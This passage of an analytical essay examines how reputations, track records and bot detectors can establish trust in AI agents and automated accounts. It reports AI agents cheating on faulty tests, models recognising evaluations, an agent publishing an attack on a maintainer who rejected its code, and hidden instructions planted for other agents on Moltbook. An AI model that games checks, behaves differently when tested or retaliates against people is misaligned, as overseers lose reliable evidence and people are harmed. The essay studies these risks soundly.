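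The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An ordinary track record would reveal little of this. Suppose one job in 100 has a faulty check. An agent that cheats on 7% of those jobs cheats about once in 1,400 jobs, so a record of 300 jobs will probably include no cheating. If the agent joins a team where it cheats on 94% of the jobs with faulty checks, the rate rises to about one job in 106. Customers may not notice even then, because cheating makes the work pass its check, and work that passes tends to get a good rating.

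Vaid's percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But similar things have happened elsewhere. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically saved every proof that passed its checks to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes misconduct that seems to have spread through a group of agents. The foundation cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents that saw the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

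Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that this would undermine the usual assumption that tests show how a model behaves in real use. Researchers have seen signs of such recognition in both leading commercial models and openly available ones, but how much it affects behaviour is less clear. According to the summary of recent work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects differ in size and direction from model to model, and one study of openly available models found small effects at most.

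Hu and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that an agent's observed behaviour isn't representative of its true behaviour. The mixed evidence doesn't support that as a general rule. If anything, agents' ability to recognise tests is a reason to value real track records, since paying customers see the agent in actual use.

### Pooling the records of copies

An AI agent's record can also be far larger than any person's, because an operator can run many copies of the same configuration. If 1,000 copies of the translation agent each do 300 jobs, their combined record is 300,000 jobs. A human translator who finished ten jobs a day, every day, would need 82 years to do as many. If all 300,000 went well, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.001%, and the expected loss on a $10,000 job of the same kind would be at most ten cents.

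Pooling also stops operators from taking advantage of luck. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, about 49 of the 1,000 copies will still get through 300 jobs without a failure, and the operator could advertise one of those, though it is no better than the others. The pooled record, with about 3,000 failures in 300,000 jobs, shows the true rate.

Customers can also test an agent themselves. Running it on 300 invoices for which they already have correct translations costs $15, at five cents an invoice. They can repeat the same invoice, or change only its layout, and use a fresh copy of the agent each time. Unlike a human translator, a fresh copy won't remember the invoice or get bored. Repetition is worthwhile because many of the failures in Kelly and colleagues' results appeared on some tries and not on others.

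Pooling works only if the copies are the same in every way that affects the job, including what they remember. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a second problem with no teammates' work to look at. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared. A pool of fresh copies is therefore a better guide to another fresh copy than to one that has spent a month working with other agents.

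The jobs in the pool must also vary. If all 300,000 invoices used one supplier's template, they would show very little about how the agent handles other templates. A flaw in the model could make every copy misread the dates on a new template, and running more copies on the old one would never expose it.

Shared flaws can also make failures happen together. An average failure rate of 1% could mean ten bad translations in every 1,000, or it could mean one day in 100 when every copy gets everything wrong, perhaps because of a faulty update to the model they all use. If the 1,000 copies each did six jobs a day, their record of 300,000 good jobs covers only 50 days, which is too few to rule out a disastrous day about once every 17 days. The difference may not matter to a company that sends the agent one invoice a month, but it should matter to one that sends 1,000 at once.

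Having a second copy of the same model check the first gives little protection against such a flaw. A different model may be better, but it can have the same weakness. On one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers.

Copies also share an operator. If the operator plans to steal the first $10,000 that a customer entrusts to the agent, 300,000 honest $1 jobs won't reveal the plan, and neither will a test with invoices.

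## Contribution histories in open-source software

Volunteers who maintain open-source software often receive code from strangers, and they have long judged those strangers partly by their earlier contributions. These records are better than most because each entry is the work itself, and a maintainer has usually read it before accepting it. Even so, an attacker used such a record to put a backdoor in XZ Utils, the compression tool mentioned earlier.

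XZ Utils is part of most versions of Linux, but it had only one active maintainer, Lasse Collin, who was unpaid. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and many useful ones followed. By June 2022 Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of that year Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. Jia Tan published their first release of XZ Utils in March 2023 and their first with a backdoor in February 2024. Five weeks later the programmer Andres Freund found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become slow.

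Jia Tan may also have had help. In spring 2022 several people with almost no other presence online complained on the project's mailing list that patches were taking too long, and some pressed for a new maintainer. Many who have studied the case think these people were working with Jia Tan or were Jia Tan under other names, which would make the complaints a small Sybil attack. Nobody has publicly proved this or identified who was behind any of the names.

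Jia Tan's record was real and took more than two years of skilled work to build, far more than 500 self-paid ratings would take. But a secret way into a large share of the world's servers would be worth much more than that work to a spy agency or a criminal group, so the attacker could accept losing the name Jia Tan.

The malicious XZ releases came from an account that the project already trusted. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the same was true of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through shared software packages. The XZ attacker had earned that trust, whereas Shai-Hulud used credentials stolen from developers who had earned it. Those developers' records may have been good evidence about them without being evidence about whoever was using their accounts.

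### Kai Gritun

On 1 February 2026 someone opened a GitHub account under the name Kai Gritun. Over the next two weeks the account made 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, and some maintainers accepted its code into their projects. Kai Gritun then cited this work in emails to other maintainers.

The security company Socket identified the account as an AI agent and described its behaviour as reputation farming. It warned that agents could build the kind of trust that made the XZ attack possible much faster than a person could. But nobody showed that any of the code was malicious or that the operator planned an attack. Socket also has a commercial interest in concern about malicious software packages, because it sells protection against them.

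Whether this was reputation farming depends on why the account did it. The emails suggest that building a record was at least part of the aim, which isn't necessarily sinister. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* notes that many people contribute for visibility or to help their careers, and treats those motives as acceptable. An agent looking for paid work would behave much like one preparing an attack.

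The comparison with XZ is also weaker than it first appears, because Jia Tan could publish releases, whereas a maintainer can read a patch before merging it. Jia Tan gained that power through more than a year of steady work on one project, while Kai Gritun sent most projects a single patch. An agent that spent two years answering bug reports and fixing small problems in all 95 projects would be more worrying. A human attacker would struggle to find the time for that, but an operator could run 95 copies of an agent.

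*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "reputation farming" more narrowly, to mean low-effort activity on GitHub issues and pull requests that are already closed or resolved, such as approving a change after someone has merged it. This adds nothing to the project but appears in the account's public activity. The paper also describes people who list a famous developer as co-author of their code, which GitHub allows without notifying the developer, and people whose profiles display someone else's statistics.

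Cheng and colleagues built a detector for eight kinds of abuse and tested it on 392 hand-labelled repositories and accounts. It scored above 89% on their measure of accuracy for every kind, but they chose a balanced set of examples, so it might do worse on ordinary accounts. The detector identifies reputation farming by looking for activity after a discussion has closed, so an account that opens new pull requests and gets them merged, as Kai Gritun did, wouldn't match.

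In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for the widely used charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from a different AI agent. The agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking Shambaugh, drawing on his contribution history. At first nobody knew who operated the agent, so there was no obvious person to complain to. The dispute was about the agent's conduct after a rejection, which a list of merged code doesn't cover.

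### Predicting which code gets merged

Some maintainers use software to check contributors' histories. 2ndSetAI's *Good Egg* looks up the author of a new pull request and gives the maintainer a trust level for that person. Its first version built a network from people's contributions across GitHub and scored each person by their place in it.

The developers tested this graph score on 5,129 pull requests from 49 repositories and reported an AUC of 0.647. This means that if one merged and one rejected pull request are picked at random, the contributor of the merged one has the higher score about 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the score is better than chance but a poor basis for turning contributors away.

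The current version drops the network by default and uses one number:

$$\text{merge rate} = \frac{\text{merged pull requests}}{\text{merged pull requests} + \text{pull requests closed without merging}}.$$

In a later study, the developers found that account age doesn't improve the prediction once the model includes the past merge rate. This is compatible with new accounts having lower merge rates, as they do in the study's data. Suppose maintainers merge 40% of pull requests from new accounts and 70% from old ones, only because more of the new accounts belong to careless people. If a new and an old account have each had 80% of their past work merged, knowing their ages may not help you predict whether their next pull requests will be merged. Good Egg still shows a notice when an account is less than a year old, but the notice doesn't affect the score.

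This result suggests that account age is mostly a rough substitute for information that maintainers could look up directly, such as an account's past merge rate. Age rules may still help against spammers who throw accounts away, since those accounts may have no past merge rate to look up.

2ndSetAI tested its own tool, which calls for some caution, although developers trying to promote a product would be unlikely to replace an elaborate score with a single fraction. A bigger problem is that the tests measure only whether maintainers merged the code. Maintainers sometimes reject good code because it duplicates other work or doesn't fit the project's plans, and they sometimes merge code that later turns out to be harmful. A study like this would have counted each of Jia Tan's useful patches as evidence that the account deserved trust.

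A merge rate is also easy to raise. Someone who corrects 20 spelling mistakes may get 19 corrections merged, a rate of 95%, and look much more trustworthy than someone who attempts 20 difficult features and gets ten merged, though a project might badly need those ten features.

Good Egg offers even less protection against an attacker who has already had code merged. If someone has a merged pull request in the repository, the tool labels them an existing contributor and skips the scoring. This saves time on regular contributors, but an attacker like Jia Tan would avoid scoring once their first harmless patch was merged. Scoring existing contributors by merge rate wouldn't fix this, because an attacker who does good work for two years will have a high merge rate.

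### The patch or the person

Reviewers say they care much more about how someone handles the current pull request than about their profile. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked what makes an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible. Only 23.4% of respondents rated an active GitHub profile as highly or extremely influential, while 82.4% gave that rating to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing. A stated wish to keep contributing ranked lowest of the factors reported, at 21.3%.

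These answers concern newcomers, so they don't show that reviewers ignore the history of people they already know. A third of respondents said they would hold a newcomer suspected of sending a careless AI-written patch to a stricter standard than an established contributor. Of the 129 usable answers about what makes reviewers feel they should treat someone with particular care, 24 mentioned an existing relationship or a commitment to the community. Reviewers may give much more weight to two years of work on their own project than to a busy profile elsewhere on GitHub.

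Reviewers were also warier of AI-written code that had passed the project's automated tests. For a change meant to tidy the code without affecting what it does, 52.3% said they would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, and 19.7% said so of an AI's. Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship, because everyone answered the question about human-written code first and the question about AI-written code put more stress on explanation.

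Reviewers may not act the way they tell researchers they do. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories. Projects closed 97.9% of them without merging, half of those within about six hours. Maintainers cited the author's profile in 82 cases, and bots did so in another 12. One bot listed "New GitHub account" among its common reasons for flagging a pull request.

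That is only about one case in 20, which fits the survey fairly well. But maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and some of them may have decided after a glance at the profile. The sample also leaves out projects that don't label slop, and 42% of the sample came from two repositories.

Focusing on the patch makes sense when the worry is bad code. Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change, so it shows more than a polished description, which anyone can generate. An AI agent can now do much of this too, but if it answers questions correctly and its tests are sound, that may be enough for the maintainer. Focusing on the patch helps less when the worry is a hidden motive. An attacker trying to win trust has good reason to be polite and test thoroughly, and Collin found Jia Tan very helpful.

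### GitHub's limits

GitHub says that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. It has responded by giving maintainers several ways to restrict outsiders. Two of them, announced in February in GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people it has already added as members.

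In June, GitHub (2026) added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access (the right to change the code directly) can have open in a repository at once. Anyone at the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

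The cap works against someone who floods a single repository. It would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, whose 103 pull requests went to 95 repositories. Even a cap of one pull request at a time in each repository could have stopped at most eight of them. GitHub acknowledges this gap in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* and says it is exploring controls that work across repositories.

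Many slop pull requests come from people who send only one. Raskin and colleagues counted 291 in a project called Click, from 256 authors, so only 35 were an author's second or later one. In Transformers, a popular library for AI models, 156 of 454 were second or later ones. A cap on pull requests per author would have more effect there, but most of the flagged ones would still have arrived.

GitHub also planned to let contributors bypass the cap automatically, based on account age, past merged work or membership of an organisation. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that the age and merged-work criteria arrived in October and that meeting either one is enough. If so, a project that switches on the age rule will exempt anyone who buys an aged account, even one that has never been used to write code.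 Requiring several merged pull requests in the same repository seems better, because an attacker would at least have to do some work there that a maintainer accepts.

Some projects don't want to exempt anyone from the cap on open pull requests. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told fellow developers of the mapping program GRASS that the bypass list would stay empty unless people complained. That way, the cap would still offer some protection if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

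### Vouching for contributors

Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, relies on people's judgment instead of a calculated score. People can't contribute to a project that uses it unless someone has vouched for them (Willison, 2026). Existing contributors can vouch for a newcomer with a comment on GitHub, or "denounce" someone, which blocks them. Each project decides who may vouch or denounce, and on what grounds.

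Whitewashing doesn't help much against a system like this, because the new account can't contribute until someone vouches for it. Buying an old account doesn't help either, unless a contributor has already vouched for it.

The weak point is the person who vouches. If everyone with a vouch can vouch for others, one attacker who gets in can admit any number of accounts, which is the problem Douceur described. A project can avoid this by letting only its maintainers vouch, but then the maintainers, who adopted Vouch because they were short of time, have to spend time on every newcomer. They can also vouch for the wrong person, as Collin presumably would have done with Jia Tan.

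The table compares how these rules would treat three kinds of contributor.

| Rule | Honest first-time contributor | Account sending one patch to each of many projects | Patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators only | Can't send code | Can't send code | Can't send code until a maintainer adds the account |
| Cap on open pull requests | Can send a few at a time | Hardly affected | Hardly affected, and exempt after gaining write access |
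| Cap with exemptions for age or merged work | Can send a few at a time | Hardly affected, and exempt if the account is old | Exempt after a wait or some good work |
| Vouch | Can't send code until someone vouches | Can't send code until someone vouches | Can't send code until someone vouches |

None of the rules separates an honest newcomer from a patient attacker at the start, when neither has done anything wrong. Clean records have the same limit, since a dishonest operator can choose when to cheat. Chiang argues that projects need more reviewers and better control over permissions. If a second maintainer had been required to check each XZ release before it was published, Jia Tan would have had to fool that person too. But the only other active maintainer was already overstretched, so the check might not have been very thorough.

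### What newcomers lose

GitHub acknowledges that restrictions on pull requests can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it makes the restrictions optional. Caps on the number of pull requests per person do the least harm, because someone with a single bug fix can still submit it. Refusing all outside pull requests does the most, and MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that some projects, including Flue and tldraw, now do this and have their own AI agents write the changes.

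A project that turns away occasional contributors loses little code. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research by Pinto and colleagues, who found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. The larger loss may be of future maintainers, because today's maintainers were once newcomers. The game engine Godot gives this as a reason to keep letting newcomers contribute. According to the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it teaches someone who may become a maintainer, and much harder to justify when the feedback goes to a machine.

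Maintainers may also reject the work of honest but inexperienced people as slop, as Raskin and colleagues warn. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which is mildly reassuring, but a beginner whose first attempt is closed within six hours, without a reason, may leave. In another study, cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests had been rejected said the experience had put them off.

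Most reviewers in the survey preferred to give newcomers a way to prove themselves. If they suspected a newcomer of sending a careless AI-written patch, 55.6% said they would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and 38.1% wanted them to discuss the problem before sending code. Only 12.6% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. Projects seem to be harsher than these answers suggest, perhaps because the ones with written policies receive more low-quality AI submissions, or because survey respondents want to sound generous.

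An honest newcomer who is asked for an explanation can write one in a few minutes, whereas waiting for an account to age or building up enough merged work takes months. But someone has to read the explanation, and an AI agent can write a good one in seconds.

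## What research on bot detection has found

Social media sites had to deal with automated accounts long before AI agents arrived. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first study of bot detection to January 2010. Researchers have since tried to judge accounts by their age, profile, timing, text and connections, which is much the same information a customer has about an unfamiliar AI agent. Most of this work concerns social bots on Twitter (now X). *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) defines these as accounts that software partly controls and that can post and interact with others automatically.

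### How Botometer scores an account

The detector that social scientists have used most is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Its early versions worked in four steps:

1. Download the account's profile, up to 200 of its recent posts and up to 100 recent posts that mention it.
2. Convert all this into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes the developers' examples, which include the account's age, the length of its name and the number of verbs in its posts.
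3. Give the features to 100 decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the account follows far more people than follow it, and then votes "bot" or "human".
4. Report the share of trees that voted "bot".

Botometer is a "supervised" detector, meaning that its software chooses the trees' questions by finding ones that separate bots from humans in a set of accounts people have already labelled. The developers trained an early version on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reports an AUC of 0.95 for it, so a random bot from that data would get a higher bot score than a random person about 95% of the time.

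A score of 0.8 means that 80 of the 100 trees voted "bot". Yang and colleagues found that many users took it to mean an 80% chance that the account was a bot. The developers later added a score that estimates this chance, but it depends heavily on the assumption that 15% of all accounts are bots.

### Why so many flagged accounts are human

Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 human accounts, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are human.

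More generally, if a share $b$ of accounts are bots, and the detector flags a share $r$ of bots and a share $f$ of people, the chance that a flagged account is a bot is

$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}.$$

The table uses the same detector throughout and changes only the share of bots.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged, per 10,000 accounts | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
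|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 24% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Developers often test detectors on data with roughly equal numbers of bots and people. If bots make up a smaller share of accounts on a real site, a larger share of the accounts the detector flags can be people, even if its error rates haven't changed.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts included American and German politicians, bots that mostly identified themselves as bots, and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. In a sample with 15% bots, they flagged every account that scored above 0.76, a threshold from an earlier study. Humans made up 41% of the flagged accounts, and about 80%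 of the bots went undetected. Their figures imply that only about 2.5% of the humans were flagged, but these made up a large share of the flagged accounts because humans outnumbered bots by almost six to one.

The scores also changed from day to day. In the largest group of self-declared bots, 27% scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. The same happened to 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Two researchers studying the same accounts in different weeks could therefore classify different ones as bots.

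Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found automation in one case. They tested Botometer's third version and acknowledge that the fourth performs better overall.

### Bots that looked like people

Some bots were hard to recognise because their creators had made them look like ordinary users. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes a candidate in Rome's mayoral election whose marketing firm used almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. The accounts had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers and friends, most of them real. They posted a few songs and quotations a day, but whenever the candidate posted, all of them reposted the message within minutes.

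The team paid 247 Twitter users to label these and other accounts, with three people judging each one. The majority correctly identified 92% of real people and 91% of older, simpler spambots, but only 24% of the newer ones. The comparison is biased in favour of the older spambots, because the team kept only participants who had passed a test that included them. Still, 24% is very low for people who had just shown they could recognise a spambot.

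BotOrNot caught 21% of the Rome bots but 95% of another group, which advertised products on Amazon, so its success with one kind of bot did not predict its success with another. Twitter had suspended 99% of a group that sent scam links, but less than 5% of each newer group. Cresci and colleagues concluded that suspension depended on how an account was designed and behaved rather than on its age.

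### Test data with accidental clues

Despite these failures, detectors kept getting excellent results in published tests. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found out why in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* by looking for the simplest rule that would work on each collection of test accounts. On the widely used collection from the 2017 spambot study, a rule that checked only whether an account had ever posted the word "earthquake" was right 98% of the time. A complex neural network did only two percentage points better.

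The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account asked people who mentioned an earthquake about their situation. The researchers kept those who answered. A detector trained on this data could learn to recognise people who post about earthquakes and fail on everyone else.

Account age was misleading for a similar reason. On a 2011 collection used to train early versions of Botometer, a rule with at most two questions reached 91%, and one of its main clues was the account's creation date. The collectors had caught active spammers over about eight months. Twitter probably removed such accounts quickly, so few were more than a month old when collection began. A detector trained on this collection could learn to classify new accounts as bots, and would then miss a spammer who bought an old one. Hays and colleagues also cite a study by Elmas and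 colleagues, whose data did not support the common belief that bots are usually new.

To see whether more data would help, the team trained detectors on nine of ten collections and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. With bots and people given equal weight, guessing would be right half the time. The detectors were right only 52–62% of the time on seven of the collections. They did better on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The detectors used only a few basic features, such as follower counts. Using richer features might improve the results, though the team doubts it.

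The labels may also be wrong. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), laypeople apparently labelled many of Botometer's training accounts, possibly relying on clues like digits in a name or a missing photo. A literature review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), still describes using paid crowdworkers as an effective way to build labelled datasets. Relying on them seems unwise for newer kinds of bot. If workers mistake three quarters of these bots for people, as they did in 2017, a detector trained on their labels will learn to make the same mistake.

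### Looking for coordination

Each of the Rome bots looked normal by itself, but it was not normal for hundreds of accounts to repost the same politician within minutes. Many researchers therefore now look for groups of accounts that act together instead of judging accounts one at a time. Cresci reviewed more than 230 detectors and found that 2018 was the first year in which most new ones analyzed groups.

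*Social Fingerprinting* (2017) describes a method that turns each account's history into a string of letters, for example P for a post, R for a repost and A for an answer. It then looks for the longest sequence that many accounts share. Many people might produce PPRA, but 500 people are very unlikely to perform the same 200 actions in the same order. Other methods link accounts that follow each other or share links to the same websites, and look for unusually dense clusters. None of these methods needs examples already labelled as bots.

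In the 2017 tests, the method based on letter sequences caught 97% of the Rome bots and 86% of the Amazon ones, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of people. However, Cresci and colleagues had identified the bots by comparing accounts with each other, which favored any method that looks for similarities. The people in the test were also strangers with no reason to act together.

Real people often act together. A politician's most devoted supporters may repost every message within minutes, and thousands of football fans post at the moment of a goal. A detector may mistake such groups for networks of bots, and testing it on random strangers can't measure how often it would. Cresci counts these false alarms among the field's unsolved problems, along with detecting small groups of bots that coordinate only loosely.

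Account age is more useful for judging groups than individuals. In the 2017 data, real users' joining dates were spread fairly evenly over the years, while the spambots' dates showed an abnormal pattern. If 400 of the translation agent's 500 reviewers had opened their accounts in the same week, a customer should be suspicious even if that week was five years ago. An operator could avoid this pattern by buying accounts of different ages, but that takes more effort than buying one large batch.

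### A network that used ChatGPT

Older bots mostly copied or repeated text, which made them easier to catch. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write original posts and replies. They called it "fox8", after one of three suspicious websites it promoted. It is apparently the same network mentioned earlier in connection with aged accounts.

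The researchers found the botnet only because its operator was careless. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request with a message containing the words "as an AI language model", and the operator's software posted some of these refusals without anyone reading them first. The researchers searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. The researchers then collected every account that linked to those sites, which gave them the botnet's 1,140 accounts.

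Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, although the websites dated only from February 2023. The study doesn't explain how the operator got the accounts. They averaged about 150 posts each, which is very few for seven years and would fit accounts that had sat idle. Nearly any minimum-age rule would have let most of them through.

Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its training data predated ChatGPT, and the accounts looked human when examined individually. Yang and Menczer then tried OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's posts. It did fairly well on a test with equal numbers of fox8 accounts and people, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Part of the problem was that the detector misjudged very short posts, scoring even "amen"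 above the threshold.

The accounts' connections were more revealing. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group interested in AI, and each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network. But the researchers had selected these accounts for sharing the same links, so this doesn't prove that looking for coordination would catch other networks. A more careful operator could also have filtered out the refusals and kept the accounts from following or replying to each other.

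Later evidence on detecting AI-written text is not much more encouraging. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments. One of them could reliably recognise only one language model, GPT-4o. That may be enough to compare averages between communities, which was the study's purpose, but an operator can choose a model that the detector doesn't reliably recognise. Outside researchers also find it harder to build better detectors for X, which ended free access to its data in 2023.

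### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-written comments to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, they created 13 accounts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which members award to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view.

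If all 13 accounts took part, they earned more than ten deltas each. The deltas were genuine ratings from people who had read the comments and found them persuasive, but they weren't evidence that the accounts were honest. Some comments relied on invented lives, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

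*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told members on 26 April. Reddit then banned all the accounts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had been able to detect many of them. That statement doesn't establish how many accounts Reddit caught before the researchers came forward, or how it caught them.

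The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that telling people would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Critics said the team had deceived people without their consent and damaged a community that depends on its members believing they are talking to each other.

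The critics have the stronger case. The researchers could have asked the moderators first without ruining the experiment, even if asking every participant might have ruined it. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who approach it beforehand. The moderators might well have refused, but that was hardly a reason not to ask. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes, though its advice wasn't binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

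### Automated accounts that deserve trust

Even a perfect bot detector would show only whether software runs an account, not whether the account is honest or good at its work. Some bots share disaster warnings or new research, and many scammers are human. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that an AI bot made discussions more varied even when it identified itself as AI.

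Treating automation as a bad sign can also punish operators who disclose it. A team at Stanford ran a fact-checking account on YouTube whose profile identified it as an AI agent. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) reports that YouTube removed many of the account's first comments, probably because they contained either links or a disclosure that they came from a bot. If the disclosure was the reason, the team could have avoided the removals by pretending to be human, as the Zurich researchers did.

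Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, was meant to admit agents and keep people out, the reverse of the usual bot-detection problem. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents register with a software key, can earn karma from votes, and can choose whether to link their account to a human operator. The homepage at one point showed more than 2.8 million agents. Because the link is optional, one person could run a thousand agents that vote for each other, and the votes would appear to come from a thousand independent voters.

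People could also pose as agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that 404 Media found a security hole that let anyone post as any agent. It also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined several widely shared screenshots behind headlines about conscious AI, and found that they came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people got around the site's checks to spread spam and hidden instructions aimed at other agents. It also stresses that a person writes the files that shape each agent's behaviour, so a harmful post may come from a real agent doing what its operator wanted.

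A clue that helps detect bots on one site may be useless on another. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one Moltbook account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. On Twitter, that rate would be a strong sign of a bot and a reason for suspicion. The paper treats it as consistent with automation, but Moltbook accounts are expected to be automated. The study didn't check whether the accounts belonged to agents.

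### Judging agents that say what they are

Once an operator declares that its translation agent is an AI, customers no longer need a bot detector like Botometer. Fluent machine-written text, regular timing and work at four in the morning are normal for such an agent. Customers want to know whether the agent is competent and honest, and whether its 500 reviewers are independent.

Base rates still matter for those questions. If 1% of translation agents steal from customers, and a fraud detector has the same error rates as in the earlier example, 85% of the agents it flags will be honest. Banning every flagged agent would do a lot of damage. It would be more sensible to check their recent work, or to limit how much money they can hold until someone has checked it.

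Fraudsters will also keep adapting. Cresci points out that researchers usually build a new detector only after they notice a new kind of bot, so the bot's operator can act freely in the meantime. An operator who can see a public trust score can try many small changes and keep the ones that raise it. Honest agents also change whenever their operators switch models. A detector trained on last year's agents may flag an honest one because it runs on a model released since.

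Looking for coordination should remain useful, but similar behaviour is weaker evidence of shared control among agents than among people. A thousand unrelated companies might use the same purchasing agent, which could pay on the same day each month and write nearly identical reviews for all of them. Someone with a thousand fake customers could also give each one different instructions and a different schedule. More direct evidence of shared control, such as a common source of funds, is therefore more valuable than similar wording or timing, although strangers who use the same exchange can also appear to share a source of funds.

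Unlike researchers studying a hidden bot, customers considering a declared agent can test how well it translates sample invoices, and can refuse to hire it unless its operator proves who they are. A market could also use proof of personhood to limit how many reviewer accounts each person controls, even if agents write all the reviews.

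## How AI agents respond to ratings and reputations

Suppose the company's purchasing software is also an AI agent. The translation agent's 500 ratings could then affect how both agents behave. Researchers have recently begun to test whether ratings make the agents that receive them behave better and help the agents that read them choose well.

### Whether a bad rating has to hurt

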